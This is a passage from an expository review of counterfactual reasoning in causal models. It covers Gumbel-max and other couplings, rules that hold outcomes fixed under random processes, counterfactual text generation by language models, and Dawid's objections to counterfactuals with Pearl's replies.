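All three models reproduce the trial exactly and satisfy stability. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula used for the Gumbel-max row, which calculates the chance that an outcome stays the same. The mechanism gives a 6% chance of a bad result because it ignores the order of the three results. It gives each result a random score and picks the highest, so if "bad" came a close second to "fair", lowering the score for "fair" can make "bad" the outcome. Haugh and Singal object that an expert might know that this treatment never makes anyone worse, and stability doesn't rule out a worse result.

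Haugh and Singal used their optimisation method to show that Gumbel-max is not the only mechanism that satisfies stability for every set of probabilities, a question Oberst and Sontag had left open. Changing as few patients' outcomes as possible also satisfies stability for a given pair of treatments, because patients leave only the outcomes that become less likely and move only to those that become more likely. In the example, this gives the first row of the table. Lorberbom and colleagues proved that no single mechanism can minimise changes for every pair of distributions over three outcomes. They suggest training a mechanism to meet a chosen goal, such as less variable estimates of treatment effects. Such training can make the computation more efficient, but it isn't evidence about what would have happened to a patient.

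*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) argues for Gumbel noise from a model in which each option has a fixed score plus its own independent noise, and the option with the highest total is chosen. Psychologists have long used this model for how people choose. If the model is correct and the choice probabilities have the usual exponential form, the noise must be Gumbel. The model might describe someone choosing between breakfast cereals, but it is less plausible for the outcome of an illness, where whatever makes a bad result more likely usually makes a good one less likely.

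Even if the assumption about the noise is right, counterfactuals can be false because the model's probabilities are wrong. Oberst and Sontag trained a treatment policy on records of 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis. They also learned a model of the disease that omitted blood sugar. Under that model, the new policy did better than the one that had treated the patients, but in the simulator it did much worse. Using Gumbel-max, they found that in 10% of the records the patient died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. These counterfactuals were false, but they were useful for finding the mistake. When Oberst and Sontag looked at one of these patients, they saw that the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low.

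*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats Gumbel-max as one of many models that fit, and computes bounds rather than choosing one. Bounds without further assumptions are often too wide to be useful, and the uncertainty builds up when a patient's condition changes over many steps. Vlontzos, Kainz and Gilligan-Lee (2021), in *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks*, instead extend monotonicity to ordered treatments and outcomes. They say that an analyst has to decide in each case whether this is reasonable.

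### Three simulators of the same events

The choice of mechanism can also hide inside a computer program. Großmann, Mukherjee and Vollmer (2024), in *Peculiarities of Counterfactual Point Process Generation*, consider a town that wonders whether it would have had fewer traffic accidents if it had not built a certain road. They compare three standard ways to simulate random events:

- **Small steps:** divide time into tiny intervals and draw a random number in each to decide whether an accident happens.
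- **Accumulated risk:** draw a random amount of risk in advance, and let the next accident happen once that much risk has built up.
- **Thinning:** propose accidents at a constant ceiling rate, then reject some at random so that the rest occur at the right rate.

Any given sequence of accidents has the same probability under all three, but they give different counterfactuals when we keep their random numbers and change the accident rate. Suppose there were accidents on days 10, 20 and 50 of a 60-day record, and the rate would have been half as high without the road. With small steps, each accident has a 50% chance of disappearing, and those that remain stay on the same day. With accumulated risk, no accident disappears, but risk builds up half as fast, so the accidents happen on days 20, 40 and 100, and the town would certainly have had two in those 60 days.

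Thinning can give either kind of answer. If we halve the accident rate but not the ceiling, some accidents disappear, as with small steps. If we halve the ceiling too, they all happen later. The ceiling is a technical setting that doesn't affect the probability of any sequence, so we could never tell from accident records which ceiling was right. The earlier *Counterfactual Temporal Point Processes* (2021) combines thinning with Gumbel-max and guarantees that lowering the rate never turns a rejected accident into a real one. Großmann and colleagues argue that all three of their simulators satisfy a reasonable form of monotonicity, so monotonicity doesn't determine which to use.

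They then simulated an epidemic among 20 people in a random contact network, where each infected person infects each contact after a random delay. When they lowered the infection rate from 0.2 to 0.19, everyone caught the disease from the same person as before, but later. This matches the accumulated-risk method. When they added five contacts to the network and kept the original rate, five people caught the disease earlier and by different routes. This is closer to the small-steps method, which can create new events.

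The epidemic is a single example on a small network, and for the added contacts Großmann and colleagues show only one of many possible random outcomes. It still shows that "a different infection rate" is too vague for a counterfactual. A less contagious virus and fewer meetings between people could reduce daily infections by the same amount but change the history in different ways.

### Choosing the coupling openly

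In the accident example, someone could choose a coupling without knowing it by choosing a simulator. De Lara proposes that analysts keep the coupling separate from the part of the model that data can test, which is the distribution of outcomes under each treatment. Analysts estimate these distributions and choose the coupling, and they can change either without affecting the other.

For Alice, we can test only the bell curve of scores at each dose. In one simple family of couplings, the only other number to choose is the correlation r between a patient's luck at the two doses. Alice's score at a dose of 6 would then follow a bell curve with mean 9.75 − 2.82r and variance 1 − r². At the two extremes, her luck stays the same (r = 1) or reverses (r = −1). If r is 0, her bad luck at a dose of 4 is irrelevant to her score at a dose of 6, so we expect the average score, 9.75.

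This makes it easy to report how much an answer depends on the untestable choice. It gives no guidance on which choice to make, and De Lara says choosing is all an analyst can do at this level. The method also needs a known causal graph and assumes no hidden factor affects more than one of the variables.

### Using differences between groups

Data can sometimes test a coupling if the model is one-to-one and researchers have measured something about the patients beforehand. Suppose the patients in Alice's trial took a fitness test first, and unfit patients scored a point lower than fit ones on a dose of 4. On a dose of 6, unfit patients should also score lower if luck stays the same, but higher if luck reverses above a dose of 5. The trial gave a dose of 6 to other fit and unfit patients, so its results can refute one of these models.

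In *Symmetries of Counterfactuals*, Braun, Daoud and Peña (2026) turn this idea into a general test. They use a proposed equation for each treatment to infer each patient's noise from their outcome. If the equations are right, the noise should have the same distribution under both treatments within each group of similar patients. The test assumes that fitness, or whatever defines the groups, is related to the outcome only through the noise.

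Passing the test doesn't show that the equations are right. Braun and colleagues prove that the models that fit the data differ from the true one by exactly those rearrangements of patients that leave every group's distribution unchanged. The more the groups differ, the fewer such rearrangements exist. In one of their simulations, where the outcome consists of two measurements, a patient's counterfactual could be anything without groups, had two possible values with two groups, and had only one with four groups.

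Braun and colleagues also applied the test to a real HIV trial, which randomly assigned 532 adults to the drug zidovudine and 522 to zidovudine plus didanosine. The trial measured two types of immune cell, CD4 and CD8, after 20 weeks. They divided patients into nine groups by their cell counts before treatment and tested three common ways of choosing a single one-to-one model. Two rank patients on one cell count and then on the other, and the third moves patients as little as possible from a standard reference distribution.

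The test rejected none of the three. Their predictions were similar, typically differing by 0.15 standard deviations, and all three predicted that the added drug would have raised the CD4 count of almost every patient. Braun and colleagues then deliberately distorted the models to find out what the test could detect. It overwhelmingly rejected a mirror-image version, even though that version fitted the overall results just as well, and it rejected rotations of 30 degrees or more. It couldn't detect rotations of 10 degrees or less, and the three models differed by less than that. The trial therefore rules out some very different counterfactuals but can't distinguish between the usual ones.

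A failed test might also mean that the groups differ in some way that affects the outcome directly. In the HIV trial, Braun and colleagues assume that earlier cell counts matter only as signs of a patient's underlying immune health. This assumption is plausible, but the same test can't check it separately.

The one-to-one assumption matters even more. Suppose that a patient's luck has two parts, a lasting part that the fitness test detects and a temporary part that would be different on another dose. Unfit patients would then score a point lower at both doses, just as they would if everyone kept their rank. Rank preservation would therefore be consistent with these scores and still give Alice a precise score of 6.93, even though nothing about her would determine her score on the other dose.

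## Counterfactuals when the process itself is random

Monotonicity, rank preservation and the Gumbel-max mechanism all assume that hidden factors fix what would happen to each patient under every treatment. If recovery instead involves real chance, no hidden fact about Anna determines whether she would have recovered without the drug. We can still ask how likely her recovery would have been, but the answer depends on how much of what actually happened we carry over into the imagined case.

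### Pearl's brief treatment of chance

Pearl tied counterfactuals to determinism. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) quotes his textbook *Causality* as saying that counterfactual concepts "can be defined only in the Laplacian framework", in which probabilities reflect ignorance. But in a short discussion of inherently random processes in the same book, Pearl says that abduction, action and prediction still work when the network gives only probabilities.

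Anna's network has no background variable that affects recovery, so we have nothing to update after seeing her recover. Without the drug, she would have had the same 40% chance of recovering as any untreated patient.

Pearl warned against using this calculation on ordinary causal Bayesian networks, because it gives every unit the probabilities of the whole population. That may be reasonable in quantum physics, where a unit is just a particular experimental set-up, but not for patients, since some may be much more sensitive to a drug than others.

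The calculation also has a flaw that appears even when the randomness is real. Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, credit Beckers with finding it and give a small example that is essentially this one. If a fair coin lands heads, the probability that it would have landed heads had nothing been different should be 100%. Pearl's steps give 50%, because there is no background variable to update and no equation to replace.

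Beckers argues that the remedy doesn't require determinism. Carrying over the background values is enough in a deterministic model, because they determine everything else. When the model includes chance, they leave some outcomes open, so we also need a separate rule for which actual outcomes to carry over.

### Equations that allow several values

We can describe chance without probabilities by letting an equation return a set of possible values instead of one. Halpern suggested this in 2000 and expected the existing theory to extend easily. Barbero (2026), in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, worked out the details and found that the theory does not extend easily.

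Barbero's examples include a cannonball that will land somewhere within a certain range and a silver atom that will hit one of two areas of a screen. The cannonball's range may reflect only our ignorance of the wind, whereas many physicists think nothing determines which area the atom will hit. The same kind of equation describes both, so using it doesn't commit us to the view that the world is fundamentally random. Beckers similarly argues that the world could be deterministic even if we can't divide it into variables with stable, deterministic equations.

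In a game that Barbero describes, a player may toss a coin with the left hand. If it lands heads, the player must toss another coin with the right hand. So far, the player has tossed neither. If the player had tossed the left coin, there would have been three possible results:

| Left coin | Does the player toss the right coin? | Right coin |
|---|---|---|
| heads | yes | heads |
| heads | yes | tails |
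| tails | no | not tossed |

A "would" claim is true if it holds in every solution, and a "might" claim is true if it holds in at least one. If the player had tossed the left coin, it would have landed heads or tails, and the right coin might have landed heads. Neither "the right coin would have landed heads" nor "the right coin would not have landed heads" is true.

Beckers applies this to a patient who is certain to die without treatment, may or may not recover with it, and dies untreated. In a deterministic model, some background value must make it true either that the patient would have recovered with treatment or that the patient would have died anyway. If the equation allows both outcomes, neither claim is true, and it is true only that the patient might have recovered and might not have.

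These equations don't show which variables are causes. In another of Barbero's examples, Bob can toss one of two coins. Whichever he picks, the possible results are heads and tails, so his choice makes no difference to the set that the equation returns. But if he tossed the first coin and got heads, the second might have landed tails if he had tossed it instead, so his choice does affect the result. Barbero and Beckers therefore both list each variable's direct causes separately. In a deterministic model, we could work them out from the equations.

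### Which random outcomes to hold fixed

Suppose Alice stands still on one planet while Bob tosses a coin on another, and it lands heads. It seems obvious that the coin would still have landed heads if Alice had jumped, and a well-known philosophical puzzle, Morgenbesser's coin, relies on a similar intuition. But if we carry over only the background variables, as we do in deterministic models, the coin might have landed tails. Barbero concludes that an intervention should change only variables downstream of the one we intervene on.

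Beckers's rule keeps more of the actual outcomes. It holds a variable's outcome fixed whenever the variable's direct causes have the same values as in the actual case, even if the variable is downstream of the change. To apply the rule, we take each variable's equation and, only for the values its direct causes actually had, replace the set of possible results with the result that occurred. We leave the rest of the equation alone and then intervene as usual. The reasoning is that we learn from an actual outcome how the mechanism behaved on this occasion with those inputs, but not how it would have behaved with others.

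The two rules disagree even when the supposition is true. Suppose Alice tosses a coin and it lands heads. Under Beckers's rule, if Alice had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads, because she did toss it and nothing has changed. Under Barbero's rule, it might have landed tails. Barbero reasons that an intervention replaces whatever led Alice to toss the coin, so the imagined toss isn't quite the one that happened.

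Barbero defends this with an example. The Swiss government decides to declare war on Luxembourg if a coin lands tails, and the coin lands heads. Under Beckers's rule, the counterfactual "if they had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads" is true, so a careless official might conclude that such tosses are safe. Barbero's rule instead implies that another toss might start a war.

Beckers replies that a claim about what would happen if someone tossed the coin again is a prediction about a future toss, not a counterfactual about this one. I agree, because the official's mistake is to use a statement about one toss to predict another. Barbero's rule also creates a problem in Anna's case. She took the drug and recovered, but under that rule we couldn't infer from her recovery that she would have recovered if she had taken it. A court asking whether the drug cured her needs to start from the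 fact that she recovered.

The disagreement also affects which general rules for deterministic counterfactuals still hold when the process is random. In the table, "weak" composition is the version with "might", and "strong" composition is the version with "would". Beckers's column assumes that we know the actual value of every variable.

| Rule | Deterministic models without feedback | Beckers | Barbero |
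|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness: a variable takes the value someone sets it to | holds | holds | holds |
| Weak composition: if W might be w while Y is y, then Y might be y if someone also set W to w | holds | holds | holds |
| Strong composition: if W would be w and Y would be y, then Y would be y if someone also set W to w | holds | holds | fails |
| Reversibility, with "might" | holds | holds | holds if we know the actual values |
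| Single outcome: whatever might happen would happen | holds | fails | fails |

Strong composition fails under Barbero's rule in the case of Alice's coin. Alice tosses the coin without any intervention, and it lands heads. Intervening to make her toss it, as she already did, should make no difference, but under the rule the result is no longer fixed as heads.

Barbero uses two switches to show why reversibility needs the actual values. Someone has pressed exactly one of them, and we don't know which. If someone made sure the left switch was pressed, both might be pressed, because the right one might already be pressed. The same holds with left and right swapped. Reversibility then implies that both might be pressed as things stand, which we know is false. This failure comes from ignorance, since nothing in the example is random. An earlier version of Barbero's axiom list included reversibility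 for all models, which Barbero later found was a mistake.

Beckers also separates counterfactuals about a completed case from those about a case where only the background values are known. Before a toss, a coin might land either way even if nobody intervenes, but afterwards the actual result is the only one possible without an intervention. Holding actual outcomes fixed matters only for completed cases, because before the toss there are none to hold fixed.

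### Adding probabilities

Beckers's rule extends to a causal Bayesian network, provided that the network is complete, meaning that it includes everything that affects each outcome. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down the actual value of every variable.
2. For each variable, find the probabilities that apply to the actual values of its direct causes. Replace them with 100% for the value that occurred, and leave its other probabilities unchanged.
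3. Set X to its imagined value and remove the arrows into it.
4. Work down the graph, multiplying probabilities.

If we don't know every actual value, we repeat the procedure for each complete set of values that fits the evidence and average the answers, giving more weight to more probable sets.

Anna took the drug and recovered, so the 60% chance of recovery with the drug becomes 100%. The 40% chance without it doesn't change, because nobody observed her without the drug. Setting X to 0 then gives a 40% chance of recovery, so her probability of necessity is 60%. This matches the deterministic model in which 24% of patients recover with or without the drug.

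For Anna, this agrees with Pearl's steps because only one variable follows the drug. We can see a difference if we add a variable Z, which is 1 if the patient is back at work within a month. Suppose 90% of patients who recover are back at work by then, compared with 10% of those who don't, and the drug affects work only through recovery. Anna took the drug, recovered and went back to work, so X, Y and Z were all 1. How likely is it that she would have been back at work without the drug?

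- **She recovers anyway (40%).** The only direct cause of Z has the same value as in the actual case, so we hold Z fixed, and she is certainly back at work.
- **She doesn't recover (60%).** The cause of Z has changed, so we let chance operate afresh, and she has a 10% chance of being back at work.

The total is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46.

If we ignored the actual outcomes, we would get 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, which is the right forecast for a new patient who won't take the drug. The difference of 0.04 is the chance that Anna would have recovered anyway but not gone back to work. Beckers's rule excludes this possibility because her recovery actually led to her going back to work.

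Suppose we know that Anna took the drug and went back to work, but not whether she recovered. Of 1,000 patients who take the drug, 540 recover and go back, and 40 go back without recovering. For a patient like the 540, the probability of going back without the drug is 0.46. For a patient like the 40, it is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.96, because if she again fails to recover, the cause of Z is unchanged and she still goes back. The weighted average is about 0.49.

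If hidden factors did fix the outcomes, the answer would be much less certain. If no hidden factor affects both recovery and work, and we again know that Anna recovered, her chance of recovering without the drug could be anywhere from 0% to 67%. If she hadn't recovered without it, her chance of being back at work would have been between 0% and 11%. Her overall chance of being back at work without the drug would therefore be between 0% and 70%. Beckers gets a single figure of 46% by assuming that the network is complete and applying the rule for carrying outcomes over.

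### Where the independence assumption comes from

Beckers's procedure treats Anna's outcome with the drug as no evidence about her outcome without it. It assumes that the potential outcomes Y₀ and Y₁ are independent given all the causes. Beckers traces this assumption through two decades of work by researchers who disagreed about much else.

In a 2000 paper best known for its attack on counterfactuals, Dawid briefly considered what to do if we had measured everything relevant about a patient. Dawid suggested treating the outcomes in "complementary universes", where the patient takes different treatments, as independent given those measurements. In 2022, Dawid and Monica Musio showed that this approach gives a single value for the probability of causation.

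James Robins and Sander Greenland defended counterfactuals in a reply published alongside Dawid's paper. They gave each person one probability of the outcome with the exposure and another without it, and assumed that the two outcomes were independent given these probabilities. They noted that this was similar to Dawid's proposal. In 2012, Tyler VanderWeele and Robins made a related assumption about sufficient causes, which are sets of conditions that together produce an effect. They gave each set a random element that determines whether the set works on a given occasion, and considered the case where these elements are independent.

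Galhotra and Halpern derive the assumption from Pearl's idea that each mechanism in a causal model is autonomous, so that we could change one without changing the others. They interpret this as probabilistic independence and apply it to every line of a network's probability tables. For Anna, this makes three things independent: whether she gets the drug, whether she would recover with it, and whether she would recover without it. The chance that she gets the drug, would recover with it and would not recover without it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18. The chance that she gets the drug and would recover either way is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12. Given that she took the drug and recovered, her probability of necessity is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.12), again three fifths.

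They prove that every deterministic model that matches a network's probabilities and has this independence gives the same answer to any counterfactual question. The answers are sums of products of the network's probabilities, so researchers who can observe all the relevant causes can estimate the answers from ordinary records without an experiment.

Part of this assumption is standard. Galhotra and Halpern cite a proof that independence between the mechanisms of different variables is equivalent to the independence relations that Bayesian networks already imply. But the proof doesn't cover independence between different lines in the table for a single variable, such as recovery with the drug and recovery without it, and Anna's answer depends on this second kind of independence. Galhotra and Halpern consider it reasonable to assume when we can observe all the direct causes, and inappropriate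 when an unobserved factor affects the outcome under several settings.

Beckers proves that Galhotra and Halpern's method is equivalent to a version of the potential-outcomes approach with independent outcomes. Beckers's own procedure gives the same answer as both to every question about a single intervention, whatever the evidence. When cause and effect each have two values, it also gives the same probability of necessity and the same share of patients the drug helps, which is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% in Anna's trial.

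The two methods stop agreeing when a question combines several suppositions. Ben went without the drug and didn't recover. Suppose we ask how likely it is that he would have recovered with the drug and also would not have recovered with it. Under the potential-outcomes version, the probability is zero, because Ben has only one outcome with the drug. Under Beckers's procedure it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, because each part of the question gets its own random draw. Beckers reads the combined question as two separate statements about what would probably have happened, and leaves open which reading is better. Zero seems clearly right for a single imagined course of treatment, while 0.24 makes sense only if we imagine giving Ben the drug on two separate occasions.

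### Can grouping create chance?

Pearl's defenders could say that a network with probabilities is always an incomplete description of a deterministic one, so independence is never needed. Beckers argues that this is false even if the world is deterministic.

The argument is about grouping the values of a cause. Suppose a switch has three positions and a lamp shows red, amber or green depending on the position. Suppose also that the positions can't be described any more finely, so there is only one way of being in position 1. A coarser variable, Z, records only whether the switch is in position 1. If it is, the lamp is red; otherwise the lamp is amber or green, each with some probability.

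To make this model deterministic again, we could add a variable W that determines whether the lamp is amber or green when the switch isn't in position 1. Beckers requires every variable to describe something real, and every combination of their values to be possible. So W must be able to take either value when the switch is in position 1. That would give two different ways of being in position 1, which contradicts the starting assumption that there is only one. The coarser model therefore has no realistic deterministic extension.

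The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the requirement that all combinations of values be possible. We could give W a third value, "does not apply", for when the switch is in position 1. The model would then be deterministic, but some combinations of Z and W would be impossible, and Beckers rules this out because we couldn't intervene on the two variables separately. We could also replace Z with the switch's position. Beckers responds that advice to choose better variables is of little use without a general test for which variables are good enough. That is a fair point about concepts such as inflation or civil war, since nobody has decided exactly which detailed states of the world count as each.

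The example doesn't show that the lamp behaves randomly. If the switch is in position 1, "if it had been in another position" covers two interventions, like the visitors' wish that their taxi driver had taken them to one of the other two restaurants. Someone who knows that the lever always moves to the next position could say that the lamp would have been amber. Beckers considers using a finer model in this way to answer questions about coarse variables, but this requires a rule for choosing among the finer interventions, which Beckers leaves for later work.

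Grouping also causes trouble for Beckers's own procedure. Suppose X is a whole number from 1 to 100, and Y and A both copy it. If we record only whether X is at most 40, and it is, then Y has a 1 in 40 chance of being 10. But if we also learn that A is 10, Y is certainly 10. A causal Bayesian network whose only common cause is the coarse variable would wrongly treat Y and A as independent given that variable. Beckers's procedure relies on this independence, and Beckers says it isn't clear how to do without it. The argument therefore shows that some realistic models lie outside Pearl's theory and some lie outside Beckers's.

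### How much the answer rests on untestable assumptions

Someone who rejects monotonicity because no trial can confirm it might say the same about completeness and independence.

Evidence can at least refute the claim that a network is complete. If a blood test predicts recovery among patients who took the same treatment, the network without the test was incomplete. In the earlier blood marker example, patients with the marker had a 90% chance of recovery with the drug and 20% without it, while patients without the marker had 30% and 60%. If the network with the marker is complete, Anna's probability of necessity is 80% if she has the marker and 40% if she doesn't. Three quarters of the patients who recover on the drug have the marker, so her probability of necessity is 70% if we don't know her result.

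Adding a variable has raised the answer from three fifths to seven tenths, although the overall recovery rates are still 60% and 40%. Another variable could change it again, and no amount of data can show that none is missing. If severity completely determined recovery, as in the severity model, the answer would be one third. Beckers accepts that completeness is hard to establish, and thinks the procedure is most useful for systems that people have built, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes.

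However, no experiment could refute independence, even if we knew that the network was complete and we could test a million identical patients.

Beckers defends treating Anna's two potential outcomes as independent by arguing that only one of them describes anything real. She took the drug, so Y₁ is her actual outcome. Y₀ only lets us write a random process as a deterministic model, and independence ensures that it adds no information. Any correlation between Y₀ and Y₁ would need some basis in the world, such as a lasting trait of Anna's, and a complete network would already include that trait.

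This is a better reason to assume independence than the idea that independence is a neutral default for any noisy process. When "noise" stands for unmeasured differences between patients, we should expect a patient's outcomes with and without the drug to be related, since a strong immune system makes recovery more likely either way. Beckers's assumption applies only after we have accounted for all such differences.

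The argument still doesn't show that independence is a fact about Anna. Someone who agrees that Y₀ describes nothing real could conclude that the question has no answer, which is close to Dawid's original objection. Beckers instead takes the answer to be the chance the outcome would have had without the drug. That seems a sensible way to use the words "would probably have" when the process is entirely random, but it is a choice about meaning that we can't settle with data.

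### What would a language model have written?

A language model is a program that continues a text. At each step, it computes a probability for every word or part of a word that could come next, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. Its developers can inspect every calculation, so language models are an unusually good test of whether full knowledge of a system is enough to answer counterfactual questions about it.

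*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), by Ivi Chatzi and colleagues, asks how a model's story about a Captain Lyra would have continued if the model had called the captain Maeve. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues, asks what a particular text would have been if researchers had altered the model that wrote it. Both papers represent the random choice of words with the Gumbel-max mechanism, infer noise that could have produced the actual text, and reuse that noise to generate the counterfactual text.

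Beckers proposes a much simpler method in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*. Each word depends directly on all the text before it, so if the prompt had been different, every later word would have had different causes, and Beckers's rule holds none of those words fixed. To find out what the model might have written, we run it on the other prompt. If only the captain's name changes, the words before the name stay the same and the model writes the rest afresh.

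Suppose a model answers one prompt with "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40% of the time, with these percentages reversed for a slightly different prompt. The model was given the first prompt and wrote "tea". What would it have written if given the second? The table compares four ways to answer this question.

| How we treat the random choice | Chance of "tea" with the other prompt |
|---|---|
| Gumbel noise, held fixed | 67% |
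| One random number, words in alphabetical order, held fixed | 67% |
| One random number, most probable word first, held fixed | 0% |
| A fresh random choice | 40% |

The middle two rows describe programs that draw a number between 0 and 1 and go down a list of words, adding up their probabilities until the total exceeds the number. If the most probable word comes first, any number below 0.6 gives "tea" for the first prompt and "coffee" for the other, and any other number gives the reverse, so the answer always changes. If the list is alphabetical, "coffee" comes first for both prompts. The first prompt then gives "tea" for numbers from 0.4 upwards and the other gives "tea" from 0.6 upwards, so the answer changes only for numbers from 0.4 up to 0.6. For any given prompt, the probability of "tea" is the same in all of these programs, as is the probability of "coffee", so nobody could tell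 the programs apart by reading their answers.

We could look inside the program. If it uses alphabetical order and the logged random number was 0.5, then with the same number it would have written "coffee" in response to the other prompt. This is an ordinary deterministic counterfactual.

The dispute is about whether holding the random numbers fixed answers the question. Beckers holds that people who ask what a language model would have written usually mean the system defined by its probabilities, and regard the random number generator as an implementation detail. An update that stopped listing the words alphabetically and used another order wouldn't make it a different model in this sense, but could change the counterfactual from "tea" to "coffee". Beckers also objects that the Gumbel method matches neither interpretation. It doesn't reproduce the program as it runs, unless the program uses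 Gumbel noise, and it replaces a random system with a deterministic one.

Even on the literal reading, it isn't always clear that the random number would have been the same. A program may draw its numbers from one sequence shared by many users' requests. A different prompt might have taken longer to process, and another request might have used the number 0.5 first. We can avoid this problem by defining the supposition as an intervention that changes the prompt and holds the number fixed, but then the number is the same only because we stipulated it.

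Beckers accepts that reusing the noise is helpful for some purposes. An engineer who wants to know why a particular run went wrong should repeat it with the saved random number. A researcher who wants to see how a small change to a prompt affects one text may also prefer shared noise, because it avoids many differences unrelated to the change. But someone who wants to know how likely the model would have been to write "tea" if the user had phrased the request differently should run the rephrased prompt many times and count how often the model writes "tea".

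## Whether experiments can test a counterfactual

Someone who can inspect every calculation in a language model may still be unable to say what it would have written under different conditions. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2000) argued that statisticians should mostly avoid such questions. He objected that nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or check the assumptions researchers make about it, even though their conclusions may depend on those assumptions.

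### Dawid's objection

Liu (2008), in *A Review of Causal Inference*, works through one of Dawid's examples, which has the same form as Alice's trial. A patient's score under treatment i is

Y_i = θ_i + β + γ_i,

where θ_i is the average for that treatment, β is luck that the patient would have under either treatment, and γ_i is luck specific to one treatment. Three statisticians could accept the results of Alice's trial at doses of 4 and 6 and still disagree about how much of the luck is shared:

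| | All luck shared | Half shared | None shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain from the higher dose | 1.93 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Standard deviation of patients' gains | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Patients who would do worse on the higher dose | none | about 3% | about 9% |

If each patient receives only one dose, no trial can provide evidence for one of the three models over the others. Dawid appealed to Jeffreys's law, the principle that models no observation could distinguish should lead to the same inferences. The three models violate this principle because they disagree about how many patients the higher dose would hurt. Dawid also called such models fatalistic, since they treat each patient's response to each dose as a fixed attribute that exists before anyone observes it.

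Dawid's alternative was decision analysis. A doctor with a new patient estimates the distribution of outcomes under each dose and picks the dose with the smallest expected loss, without having to consider jointly what would happen to one person under two doses. Williamson (2024) similarly treats causal inference as a set of predictions for finite populations, one treatment at a time, using only assumptions that researchers can test.

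The Causal Hierarchy Theorem later confirmed that rivals like the three statisticians exist for almost every model. But Dawid never claimed that decision analysis could answer every question. "Will aspirin help my headache?" needs no counterfactual, but Dawid thought that "Did the aspirin cure it?" needs one. Dawid (2014) still held this view and objected to Pearl's use of the same mathematics for both questions.

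### The replies

In *Comment*, one of several replies the journal printed alongside Dawid's paper, Pearl compared counterfactuals to Ohm's law, which says that the voltage across a resistor is proportional to the current. The law implies that if the current had been twice as large, the voltage would have been too. Nobody can pass both currents through the resistor at once, but physicists can test the law by changing the current. Pearl regarded counterfactuals as shorthand for predictions like this one. On this view, "The aspirin cured my headache" implies that aspirin will help with the next headache, and researchers can check this by following people through many headaches, provided the people don't change.

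Suppose 60% of headaches clear with aspirin and 40% without it. Researchers find people whose last headache cleared with aspirin, and flip a coin to decide whether each person takes it for the next one. If each person has a lasting severity, as in Anna's severity model, the next headache will clear for everyone who takes aspirin and for two thirds of those who don't. If nothing relevant lasts from one headache to the next, the figures will be 60% and 40% again.

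The experiment can therefore refute lasting severity. But a result of 60% and 40% has two explanations. Each headache might clear or persist by real chance, or its own severity might determine whether it clears. In the second case, there was a two-thirds chance that the last headache would have cleared anyway, but its severity disappeared with it. Pearl's test works only to the extent that the relevant characteristics last. A resistor's characteristics last, but Anna's illness may not come back, and if it does, it may not be the same.

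Pearl also argued that Dawid's warning was either empty or contradictory. He reasoned that if a conclusion has no practical consequences, it doesn't matter that it depends on untestable assumptions, and if it does have consequences, they provide a test. However, practical consequences don't always provide a test. A ruling that a drug killed a patient can cost a company millions, but nothing that happens after the payment will show whether the patient would have lived without the drug.

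Pearl's better argument is that we should restrict the questions we ask rather than the models we use. All three statisticians in the table have untestable beliefs about luck but agree on the average gain, which a trial can check. Pearl compared Dawid's policy to banning division to prevent division by zero. According to Liu, Dawid answered that such models make it too easy to draw conclusions that depend on arbitrary choices.

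De Lara's point about noise terms supports this worry, because analysts can fix the answer to every counterfactual without meaning to. But warning readers about this requires describing the possible pairings, which is impossible in Dawid's language. Reporting the whole range of answers deals with the problem better than avoiding the question.

James Robins and Sander Greenland objected that Dawid had concentrated on randomised experiments in which everyone takes the assigned treatment. They argued that counterfactuals, or something logically equivalent, are unavoidable in observational studies and in "broken" experiments, where some people don't take the treatment they were assigned. The PeptAid mailing was one such experiment, and Balke and Pearl found the range for its average effect by asking how each person would respond with and without a sample.

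Pearl added that Dawid accepted such ranges as meaningful, although the populations at either end of them consist entirely of people with fixed responses, an idea Dawid called fatalistic. This shows that fixed responses are useful in calculations, but not that anybody has them. Glenn Shafer, a commentator more sympathetic to Dawid, pointed out that a statistician can use them for convenience without believing in them.

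### Which counterfactuals researchers can sample

Some counterfactual quantities are as easy to measure as the effect of a drug. In the invented lawsuit about Mr. A, the important question was how many of the patients who chose the drug would have died without it. Tian and Pearl calculated this by subtraction. Researchers could also measure it directly by asking patients which option they would choose, recording the answer, and then flipping a coin to decide which they get. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, credit this procedure, called counterfactual randomisation, to Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Pearl.

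With 2,000 patients like those in the lawsuit, the expected deaths would be:

| | Would choose the drug | Would avoid it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 assigned to the drug | 1 of 500 | 15 of 500 | 16 |
| 1,000 assigned to no drug | 0 of 500 | 14 of 500 | 14 |

The last column shows the manufacturer's original trial. The difference between the two kinds of patient would have been visible in that trial if someone had asked the patients which treatment they wanted.

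Counterfactual randomisation gives more information than subtraction when there are more than two options. Suppose patients can choose a new drug, an old drug or nothing. A trial gives the death rate if nobody is treated, and records give the death rate among those who chose nothing. Subtraction then gives the combined deaths the other two groups would have had without treatment, but not the number in each group. The procedure measures each group separately. It relies on patients stating the choice they would have acted on, but having to think about the question might change that choice.

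Even Dawid's approach can express the effect of a treatment on the people who would choose it. Richardson and Robins point out that the updated version of his theory needs a variable for the treatment a person intends to take, and that this variable is enough to express the effect. Dawid (2024) responds by comparing the two approaches in *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*.

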